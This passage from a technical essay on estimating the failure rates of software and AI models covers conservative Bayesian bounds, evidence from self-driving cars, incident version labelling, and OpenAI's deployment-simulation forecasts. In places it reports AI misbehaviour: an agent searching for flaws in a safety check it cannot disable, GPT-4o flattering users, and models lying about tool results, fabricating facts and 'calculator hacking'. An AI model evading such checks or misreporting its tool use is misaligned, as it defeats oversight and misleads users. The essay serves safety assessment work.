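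The frozen model will also make mistakes of its own, which these repairs may not prevent. One way to allow for them is to add a constant rate, c, to the Goel–Okumoto curve (this c is separate from the factors in the earlier equation):

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) + ct

As the engineers remove faults from the surrounding code, the failure rate falls towards c instead of zero. If the model causes three failures a month, the count will never stay much below three, however good the code becomes. An analyst who left out c would expect the failure rate to fall towards zero.

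The conditions are hard to meet even here. A company that rents its model from a provider may not know whether the provider has changed it. Attackers may switch to another kind of prompt injection when a patch stops the first. And Pan and colleagues found no public dataset of agents' failures in the field that also records exposure, software versions and tools, so nobody outside the companies can check how well growth models work for agents.

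For rare and dangerous actions, Pan and colleagues recommend a separate check that the agent cannot disable. This resembles Littlewood's simple backup, but his calculation assumes that a flaw in the backup does not make the main system more likely to fail. An agent that searches for ways around its controls could violate that assumption. If the agent found any flaw that existed in the check and then attempted a forbidden action, the chance of failure in the earlier example would be one in 100 instead of one in a million.

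## Carrying evidence from an old version to its replacement

Developers usually replace a system because they think the new version is better, but the old version may have a long, good record while the new one has little or none. A developer who ignores the old record has to gather evidence from scratch for every release. Counting all of it, however, can let years of success with the old version outweigh early signs that the new one is worse.

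Safety rules differ on whether evidence from an old version can count for its replacement. The international standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Other rules allow comparison with an existing system. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a simpler approval process for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

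### Giving the old record a weight

Suppose the old version failed 12 times in 10 million uses, or 1.2 times per million, and the new one has failed three times in its first 500,000, or 6 times per million. A compromise between ignoring the old record and counting it in full is to multiply both its failures and its uses by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.2, the old record counts as 2.4 failures in 2 million uses.

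The Gamma–Poisson model turns this into an estimate. It assumes that failures follow a Poisson process with an unknown rate, and it describes the analyst's beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution. This distribution has two parameters, which work like a number of failures and an amount of exposure, and its average is the first divided by the second. To update it, the analyst adds the new failures to one and the new exposure to the other. For an analyst with no other information, the expected number of failures per million uses is

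(12w + 3) / (10w + 0.5)

A weight of zero gives the new version's own rate of 6. The table shows the results for other weights. Its last column shows the probability of exactly three failures in the new version's 500,000 uses, based only on the weighted old record.

| Weight on the old record | Estimated failures per million uses | Probability of three new failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.2 | 2.2% |
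| 0.05 | 3.6 | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.2% |

One can choose the weight that best predicts the new data, which here is about 0.05. Weights of 0.01 and 1 predict the three failures equally well, and only slightly worse than 0.05 does, but they give estimates that differ by more than a factor of three. The analyst therefore has to choose the weight mostly by judging how similar the two versions are. More data on the new version would help with this choice, but would also reduce the need for the old record.

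### The worst case that the evidence allows

A weight of 0.2 is hard to defend, because it isn't a claim about the system that anyone could check. Ordinary Bayesian analysis has a similar problem because it requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the analyst sees the data. Few people can justify a prior in detail, and the details they can't justify may make the result too favourable.

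*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior compatible with those beliefs, and reports the worst result any of these priors gives.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new system that is thought to be better than the old one. In their simplest case, the old system has been in use for so long that the assessor knows its probability of failing on each use, p. The assessor also has a confidence, c, that the new system is no worse, and claims nothing else about it. There are then two possibilities:

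- With probability c, the new system is no worse, so its failure probability is at most p.
- With probability 1 − c, it is worse, and its failure probability could be as high as 1.

The new system's expected failure probability is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

Suppose the old system failed once in 10,000 uses, so p is 0.0001, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, so c is 0.9. The bound is 0.00009 + 0.1, or about 0.1. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. If the old system had been ten times more reliable, the bound would still be about 0.1. To bring the bound down to twice the old failure probability, the assessor would need to be about 99.99% confident that the new system is no worse.

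The bound is so high because it allows for a new system that fails every time. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) lets the assessor replace that failure probability of 1 with a lower figure if there is good reason to rule out anything worse. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an imaginary example with airliners. If 90% of newly certified models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is one of the bad 10%. If other evidence showed that even the bad models crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the bound would fall to about one in 100,000.

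### What tests of the new version add

A system that fails every time would fail its first test, so even a few successful tests make a big difference. Suppose the new system passes n independent tests that represent real use. If its failure probability is z, the chance of this is (1 − z)ⁿ. The assessor gives each possibility a weight in proportion to how well it predicted the test results, and the expected failure probability becomes

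[c × p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ]

The variable z is the failure probability if the new system is worse than the old one. A cautious assessor uses whichever z gives the highest result. That value is 1 before testing and about 0.0011 after 1,000 successful tests, because a system with a much higher failure probability would probably have failed a test, and one with a much lower failure probability would add less to the result. With p at 0.0001 and c at 0.9, the bound falls as follows.

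| Tests without a failure | Highest expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1001 |
| 10 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.00049 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 |

The old record is now useful. Without it, an observer who initially considered every failure probability equally plausible would expect a failure probability of about 0.001 after 1,000 successful tests, which is seven times the figure in the table.

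But no number of tests can bring the bound below 0.0001, the old system's failure probability, because the assessor has said only that the new system is probably no worse, so it may be exactly as good. Littlewood and colleagues find that evidence that the old system might be much better than its record proves can get the assessor below this limit. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and the bound for the new one after 10,000 tests is 0.001. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, the bound drops to 0.000037. That belief may be reasonable for simple software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but not for an AI model that has already failed in use.

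### Why the old system's odds are too favourable

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic rather than cautious to start from beliefs about the old system and update them with the new system's test results, even for someone who is certain that the new system is no worse.

Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely failure rates for the old system, once in 10,000 uses and once in 100. The developer assumes these two rates are also equally likely for the new system, which then passes 1,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails once in 100 uses has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing that. The developer therefore nearly rules out the higher rate and expects one failure in 10,000 uses.

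Now suppose the engineers' changes helped only if the old system was the bad one, by reducing its failures from once in 100 uses to once in 1,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. Even after the new system passes them, there is a 29% chance that it fails this often, and its expected failure probability is 0.00036, or 3.6 times the developer's estimate. The new system is at least as good as the old one whether the old one was good or bad, but the improvement to the bad one has made its remaining faults harder to find by testing.

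The error from reusing beliefs about the old system can grow as the new one is tested. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's expected failure probability is 0.001 and the new system is known to be no worse. Before testing, the worst case for the new system is the same as the result from reusing the old beliefs. After 100,000 successful tests, the worst case is 0.000026, about three times the result from reusing the old beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the general point that whether a prior is cautious depends on the data and on the claim it has to support.

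### Self-driving cars in a new season or city

The same mathematics applies when only the system's surroundings change, if the assessor has some confidence that the new ones are no more demanding. That belief was wrong for the Ariane 4 software that engineers reused on Ariane 5. Much of the recent work is about self-driving cars, whose software and surroundings both change often.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the common practice of reusing either all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 80% confident for each season that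 it fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios.

The goal is to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the lowest confidence in this claim compatible with the assessor's beliefs is 84%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to about 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that these 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds progressively less. The main weakness is that the calculation assumes 90% confidence that the car does no worse in summer than in winter. The drop from 14% to 9% supports the direction of the change, but the calculation doesn't derive the 90% from it. The paper also keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to future work.

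More evidence from the old situation can even reduce confidence in the new one, as an earlier example from Salako and colleagues shows. A company tests a car in City A and wants to use it in City B. It needs 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles in City B, which is about the rate for human drivers. For each city, the company starts with 90% confidence that the true rate is 100 times lower than this limit. If it ignored the evidence from City A, it would have to drive 75.5 million miles in City B without a fatal accident.

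Suppose the company is 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous in City B. By Salako and colleagues' formula, 460 million miles without a fatal accident in City A would reduce the requirement in City B to about 17 million. But if the company had driven 7.55 billion such miles in City A, it would need about 87 million in City B, more than if it had ignored City A. The better the car's record in City A, the harder it is to match in City B. The company's stated beliefs allow for a car that is nearly perfect in City A and mediocre in City B, and each further safe mile in City A makes this case more plausible.

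Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this effect with a stronger belief, which can also apply to software changes. The assessor must have confidence c that the new version is no worse, however safe the old one turns out to be. More safe use of the old version then never reduces confidence in the new one. With an unlimited amount of it, the lowest confidence that the new version meets its target is

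c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ]

- q is the highest acceptable failure probability.
- ε (epsilon) is a lower failure probability that the developers were aiming for.
- n is the number of uses of the new version without a failure.

When n is zero, the formula reduces to c, so a perfect record for the old version, however long, can't guarantee more confidence in an untested new version than the assessor has in the change itself. With the figures for the two cities and a c of 95%, raising the guaranteed confidence to 98% takes 100 million safe miles with the new version.

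All these calculations also depend on good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The study covers a single version, but if a company uses an old version's records to assess its replacement, any gaps in those records affect the new assessment too.

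### Confidence in a new AI model

An AI developer using these methods would need a value for c, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it. They suggest that 0.5 may be a cautious choice for a bug fix, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. But a c of 0.5 gives a bound of about 0.5 before testing, and a new AI model changes far more than a bug fix does.

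Salako and colleagues recommend basing c on how often similar changes have made things worse. By Littlewood and Strigini's (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, eight consecutive releases that were each no worse than the one before would justify a c of 0.9, and 98 would justify 0.99. But the developer would have to know that each release was no worse, which is hard to establish when failures are rare. New abilities also make the next release less like the earlier ones.

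The best reason for a high c is that the new version can fail only where the old one would have failed too. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If a developer keeps an AI model unchanged and adds a check that blocks some of its actions, the result should be no more dangerous, unless the check has a design error or blocks an action that was needed for safety. Retraining gives no such assurance, because it can make any failure mode more common. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a change meant to improve a car's performance may not make it safer. Similarly, an AI model's better scores on coding or mathematics tests would be weak evidence of a high c for dangerous failures.

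New abilities create a further problem because they can let a new model fail in ways the old one could not. The old model's probability p of such a failure was zero, so the new model is "no worse" only if it never fails that way either.

A developer could instead apply the old record only to tasks that the old model did. Suppose these make up 80% of the new model's work, with p at 0.0001 and c at 0.9, and the new model passes 1,000 tests on them. The worst-case failure probability on these tasks is then 0.00014. If the model also passes 1,000 tests on the other 20%, which are new kinds of task, an observer who started with no opinion would expect a failure probability of about 0.001 on those. The average over all tasks is then about 0.0003, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the new tasks.

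The developer can also measure the change directly on the old tasks. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes running both versions on the same random sample of real inputs and using the old version to reduce the number of results people have to check. Suppose the old version is known to fail on 40 of 100,000 tasks, and the two versions give different results on 500. Reviewers check those 500 and find that the new version fails on 12 tasks where the old one succeeded, and succeeds on 30 where the old one failed. If they missed no failures among the other differences, the new version fails on 40 + 12 − 30 = 22 tasks. This works best when results are easy to compare. Two language models will almost always word their answers differently, so the developer would need to compare what the answers achieve, such as whether the code runs. Even 100,000 comparisons would probably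 not reveal failures that happen once in a million tasks.

When c can't be high, the developer can still try to limit the worst case. Suppose a separate check stops at least 99% of failures before they do harm, however often the model fails. Then even a model that failed every time would do harm in at most 1% of uses. With p at 0.0001 and c at 0.9, the check lowers the bound before testing from about 0.1 to about 0.001. But the developer would need evidence for the 99% figure, and evidence from the old model may not be enough if the new one is better at getting around the check.

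## Knowing which model version failed

Anyone who compares an AI model with its replacement has to know which one produced each failure. Many incident reports don't name a model, and those that do often give only a product name, which can cover many versions.

A model version includes its serving software as well as its weights, instructions, tools and safeguards. The serving software sends each request to a server and turns the model's calculations into text, so a fault in it can cause failures even if nothing else changes. Developers can change any of these parts without changing the name that users see. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name.

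How much a name reveals depends on how the company serves the model:

- A dated snapshot has a name that includes a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The weights behind it should stay the same.
- A moving alias is a name without a date, such as gpt-4o. The company can point it to newer weights at any time.
- Routing software chooses which model or server handles a request. Two people who use the same product in the same minute can therefore get answers from different versions.
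- A server-side change alters the software, settings or hidden instructions around the weights. It can affect even customers who ask for a dated snapshot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

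OpenAI's tests had not caught this. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

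ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In less than a week, they had used at least three versions: the old model, the new one, and the new one with revised instructions. The date alone would identify the version behind a harmful conversation on the Saturday, but on the Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday, different users could have had different versions at the same time. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so someone who logged an incident that weekend would probably have written only "GPT-4o". If a user's delusion grew over weeks of conversation, several versions could have contributed to it.

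### Claude's overlapping bugs

The three bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 were all in the serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how they overlapped.

The first began on 5 August, when the routing software started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

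The second bug began on 25 August and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a rewrite of the code that picks each word. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a compiler. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual mix of feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Between 2 and 12 September, the engineers fixed the bugs on the company's main servers or reversed the changes that caused them.

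The first bug would have been hard to find from failure counts because it affected such a small share of requests. Suppose a misrouted request was ten times as likely to fail as a normal one. The overall failure rate would rise by only 7% with 0.8% of requests misrouted, compared with 144% with 16% misrouted.

An outside record would have shown complaints about "Sonnet 4" but no sign that anything had changed. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two of the bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began. It omitted the bug that inserted foreign characters, although Anthropic had already reversed the change that caused it. Only the full account of 17 September described all three. Even with that account, nobody outside the company could tell whether a particular failure on 31 August came from a misrouted request. Knowing where the customer bought access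 would help, because misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, or 0.0004% on Google's.

### Five versions in seven weeks

A similar episode in 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes. First, the company lowered the default effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Second, an update meant to clear old reasoning once, after a user had been away for more than an hour, kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Third, the company added a line to the model's hidden instructions telling it to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. The table shows what a user of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would have had by default.

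| Dates in 2026 | Effort | Reasoning bug | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

The table alone shows five versions of one named model. Users could also choose their own effort setting, and companies that connected to the same model without Claude Code had none of these problems.

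Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but initially neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced them. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from its engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and the limits lowered the score on one of them by 3%.

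### Variation under one name

These three cases became public because many users complained. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a broader view of how much a model's behaviour varies in ordinary use. The researchers had an AI model check ChatGPT's replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content. They then compared the week-to-week variation within one model's deployment with the change from each model to the next.

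The median variation was larger within a deployment than between successive deployments, but the largest shifts came between models. For example, hateful content rose from 11 to 38 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Graphic violence, however, stayed at about 11 cases per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated the hidden instructions and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Changing the instructions creates a new version, so some of the variation "within" a model may be variation between versions that share a name. Some may also come from changes in what people used ChatGPT for.

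Chance probably contributed to the variation too. The study used about 200,000 conversations from the 14 weeks when GPT-5 was the latest model, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from this sample, a misbehaviour that occurs in ten of every 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice a week, and its measured rate would vary widely even if nothing had changed. The finding is a reason not to assume that a named model has one fixed failure rate, but it doesn't show how much of the variation came from new versions.

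### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose two versions get equal use, and one fails twice per million uses while the other fails ten times. If the record credits 30% of each version's failures to the other, their apparent failure rates per million are

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

The worse version now seems to fail 1.7 times as often as the better one, instead of five times. The apparent gap between their failure rates has shrunk from 8 to 3.2, or 40% of its true size. The total number of failures, which determines how much the gap varies by chance, has not changed, so an analyst would need data from 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as much use to show with the same confidence that the versions differ. The developer may have replaced both versions by then.

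An analyst who knows the share of wrong labels can correct for them. Dividing the gap of 3.2 by 0.4 gives the true gap of 8, and the average of the two rates is still 6, so the rates must be 2 and 10. A developer could estimate the share by checking a sample of reports against its logs, but the correction is sensitive to errors in that estimate. An analyst who thought 20% of the labels were wrong would calculate rates of 3.3 and 8.7, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 5.

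Wrong labels can also create a false difference in failure rates when one version has had much more use than the other. Suppose both versions fail twice per million uses, but the old one has had 90 million uses and the new one only 10 million, so the true counts are 180 failures and 20. If 30% of each version's failures are recorded under the other version, the new version appears to have 68 failures, or 6.8 per million, and the old one 132, or about 1.5 per million. The new version then appears to fail more than four times as often as the old one, and the developer might withdraw it for no good reason. This error can affect any new release in its first days, when the old version has had most of the use.

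Missing labels matter less if they are equally common for both versions, because the ratio of their failure rates stays the same. But suppose that, in the first example, reports identify the version in 60% of the better version's failures and only 20% of the worse version's. The apparent rates are then 1.2 and 2 per million, and the ratio is again 1.7.

### What reports ask for

Incident records often omit the model involved. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public register of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of it, named the model in 119 of 289 cases as of 17 November 2026. Some of these gaps are hard to avoid, because in 110 of the cases a security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the attackers' code, which may not reveal which model wrote it.

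US rules for reporting crashes of cars with automated driving systems are more demanding. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the road safety regulator's crash data up to June 2025, lists separate fields for the versions of the overall system, its hardware and its software. Companies could mark each version as unknown or claim it was confidential.

NHTSA asks companies for an "automation feature version" in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which replaced the earlier rules. Companies can still claim that the version is confidential. The public data then show only that it was redacted, so outside researchers can't compare versions, though NHTSA can. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the rules let companies redact details that may be critical. Companies must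 update a report on a serious crash when they learn something new about certain items, but the version is not one of them.

The OECD's proposed international standard requires less. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for a report, seven of them mandatory. The name and version of the AI system is an optional free-text item, so a report could give only "ChatGPT". The date of the incident is also optional, and without it nobody could look up the version later. The framework is meant for anyone who wants to report an incident, including users, who often have no way of knowing the version.

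Under the EU's AI Act, the companies that provide AI systems have to file the incident reports, and they are much better placed to know which version failed. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate entries for the dates between which the incident took place and the date and time when someone detected it. The distinction matters when a failure goes unnoticed through several updates. The draft also has a section on the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. A separate form covers the most powerful general-purpose models. But these reports go to the authorities, so they will help outside researchers only if the authorities publish enough of their contents.

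### A minimum record

Developers could solve most of the problem by attaching a version code to every response. The code would change whenever the developer changed the weights, hidden instructions, tools, safeguards, default settings or serving software. It would not have to reveal what had changed, so it could protect trade secrets and still let outsiders sort failures by version. To attribute a failure, an analyst would need:

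- the version code, or one for each step if an agent worked on the task through an update
- the time of the failure, and the product or platform on which it happened
- any settings that the user had changed
- a request number, with which the developer could find the server and the logs
- the developer's figures for how much use each version code had received

In the GPT-4o case, the codes would have distinguished the new model from the old one even on days both were in service. For the misrouted Claude requests, the code would have to come from the server that produced the answer, because the routing software was at fault. In the Claude Code case, the code would have to identify the program on the user's computer as well as the model.

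Such detailed records would divide the evidence into small pieces. If a service handled ten million tasks a day and changed something every day, each code would cover only ten million tasks. By the rule of three, even a day without failures would show only that the version failed less than about three times in ten million tasks. Analysts would often have to pool versions they judged similar. With separate codes, they could check that judgment against the data and split the versions again if it proved wrong.

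## Forecasting a new model's failures from tests and past use

Before releasing an AI model, a developer has two incomplete sources of evidence about how often it will fail. Records of past use show what happened when real people used an older model. Pre-release tests show what the new model does, but mostly on tasks that testers invented or chose for their difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones to argue that severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

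The two sources are hard to combine because a failure rate depends on both the model and its operational profile. If D(h) is the share of use that consists of situation h, and f(h) is the chance that the model fails in that situation, the overall failure rate is

λ = D(h₁)f(h₁) + D(h₂)f(h₂) + …

Records of past use measure the old model's failure rates rather than the new one's, and tests measure the new model on a different mix of conversations from its actual use. Suppose an old model fails in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations and ten of every 10,000 medical ones. Its replacement fails equally often in ordinary conversations but twice as often in medical ones. People also ask the new model more medical questions, and half of the developer's tests are medical.

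| Evidence | Model | Medical share | Failures per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | Old | 10% | 1.9 |
| Tests | New | 50% | 10.5 |
| Old conversations, new model | New | 10% | 2.9 |
| Real use after release | New | 20% | 4.8 |

The third row comes closest to the truth. It uses the new model's f, so its only error comes from the change in what people ask.

### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

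OpenAI has tried this approach, which it calls deployment simulation, on ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues picked random user messages from conversations with an old model, cut each conversation off after that message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged became the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's real replies. Using the same grader makes the forecast and the observed rate comparable, but if the grader always missed a certain failure, neither would include it and the forecast would still look accurate.

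The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. It left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts, and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 of which involved harmful or forbidden content, such as encouraging emotional dependence. The others included lying about tool results and references in the model's reasoning to being tested.

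The researchers publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The analyses of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that each misbehaviour will remain as common as it was with the last model. The second used OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These tests covered nine kinds of forbidden content.

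### How accurate the forecasts were

The rates of those nine kinds of content changed 27 times across the three releases, 13 times by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 large changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven, about as many as expected by chance. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where the prompts had triggered no failures in any of the models and so could not show a change. The simulation had no advantage on the 14 smaller changes, where it was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times.

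Forecasting the size of a rate was harder. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
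| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in the first three rows and less accurate in the last three. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as the simulation predicted. The previous rate was also too low, but only by a factor of about three.

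The simulation was closer than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues also scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the observed number of cases. On average, the previous rate scored slightly better. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method had an advantage, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about 66% of the time.

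That figure includes corrections that the researchers made after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts and baselines as registered on 20 April, the simulation won 12 categories and the p-value was 0.20. But that version put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the simulation look better. Neither version is good evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall.

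### When the previous rate is good enough

The previous-rate baseline assumes that a new model will fail at the same rate as the last one. This was often a good approximation for GPT-5.4. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in six of those nine the previous rate was a better forecast than the simulation. When a rate changes little, the old rate is already nearly right, while a simulation adds its own errors. Hydrologists face the same trade-off when they decide whether to fit a trend to a short flood record.

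In eight of the 11 categories that changed more, the simulation's forecast was closer to the outcome than the old rate was. A developer can't use this result directly, because it sorts the categories by what happened after the release. Before the release, the developer knows only how far the forecast is from the old rate. In Williams and colleagues' published figures, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the forecast was closer to the outcome in four of them. In this release, a forecast of a large change was no more reliable than the assumption of no change. Eight categories from one release are too few to show whether this holds for other releases, or to choose weights for averaging the forecast with the old rate.

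Still, assuming that the previous rate will hold can never predict a change. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Simulated replies can also reveal a new failure mode, for which there is no previous rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

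In a further experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to messages from its own real conversations. Because the model and the users' requests were the same, any difference between these replies and the real ones had to come from chance or from flaws in the simulation. Most of the largest forecasting errors remained, which suggests that changes in users' requests were not their main cause. Without the flaws, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service, and they have since fixed it.

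What people asked for (D in the equation) had changed little between GPT-5.2's conversations, which ended in January, and GPT-5.4's in March. How the model responded (f) had changed a lot for some kinds of misbehaviour. The assumption that people would keep asking for similar things was therefore safer than the assumption that the new model would respond in the same way. The evidence covers only a few months of ordinary chat, and Williams and colleagues caution against extending it to a model with very different abilities. They also suspect that replaying only the most recent conversations would have worked better, since failure rates varied even while the same model was in use.

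One could correct a forecast by simulating the old model too, then scaling the forecast by the ratio of the old model's real rate to its simulated rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by that ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same method would have made the forecast for help with non-violent crime worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4. The simulation's errors are not stable enough for this correction to improve every forecast.

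### Agents and outside testers

An agent is harder to simulate because its next step depends on what its tools return. The developer can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems, since it might cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model invent the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

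When the tool simulator had no help, its invented responses were easy to spot. An AI judge asked which of two continuations was real picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in simulated and real GPT-5.4 tasks. The original transcript helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, and new failure modes seem most likely in those cases.

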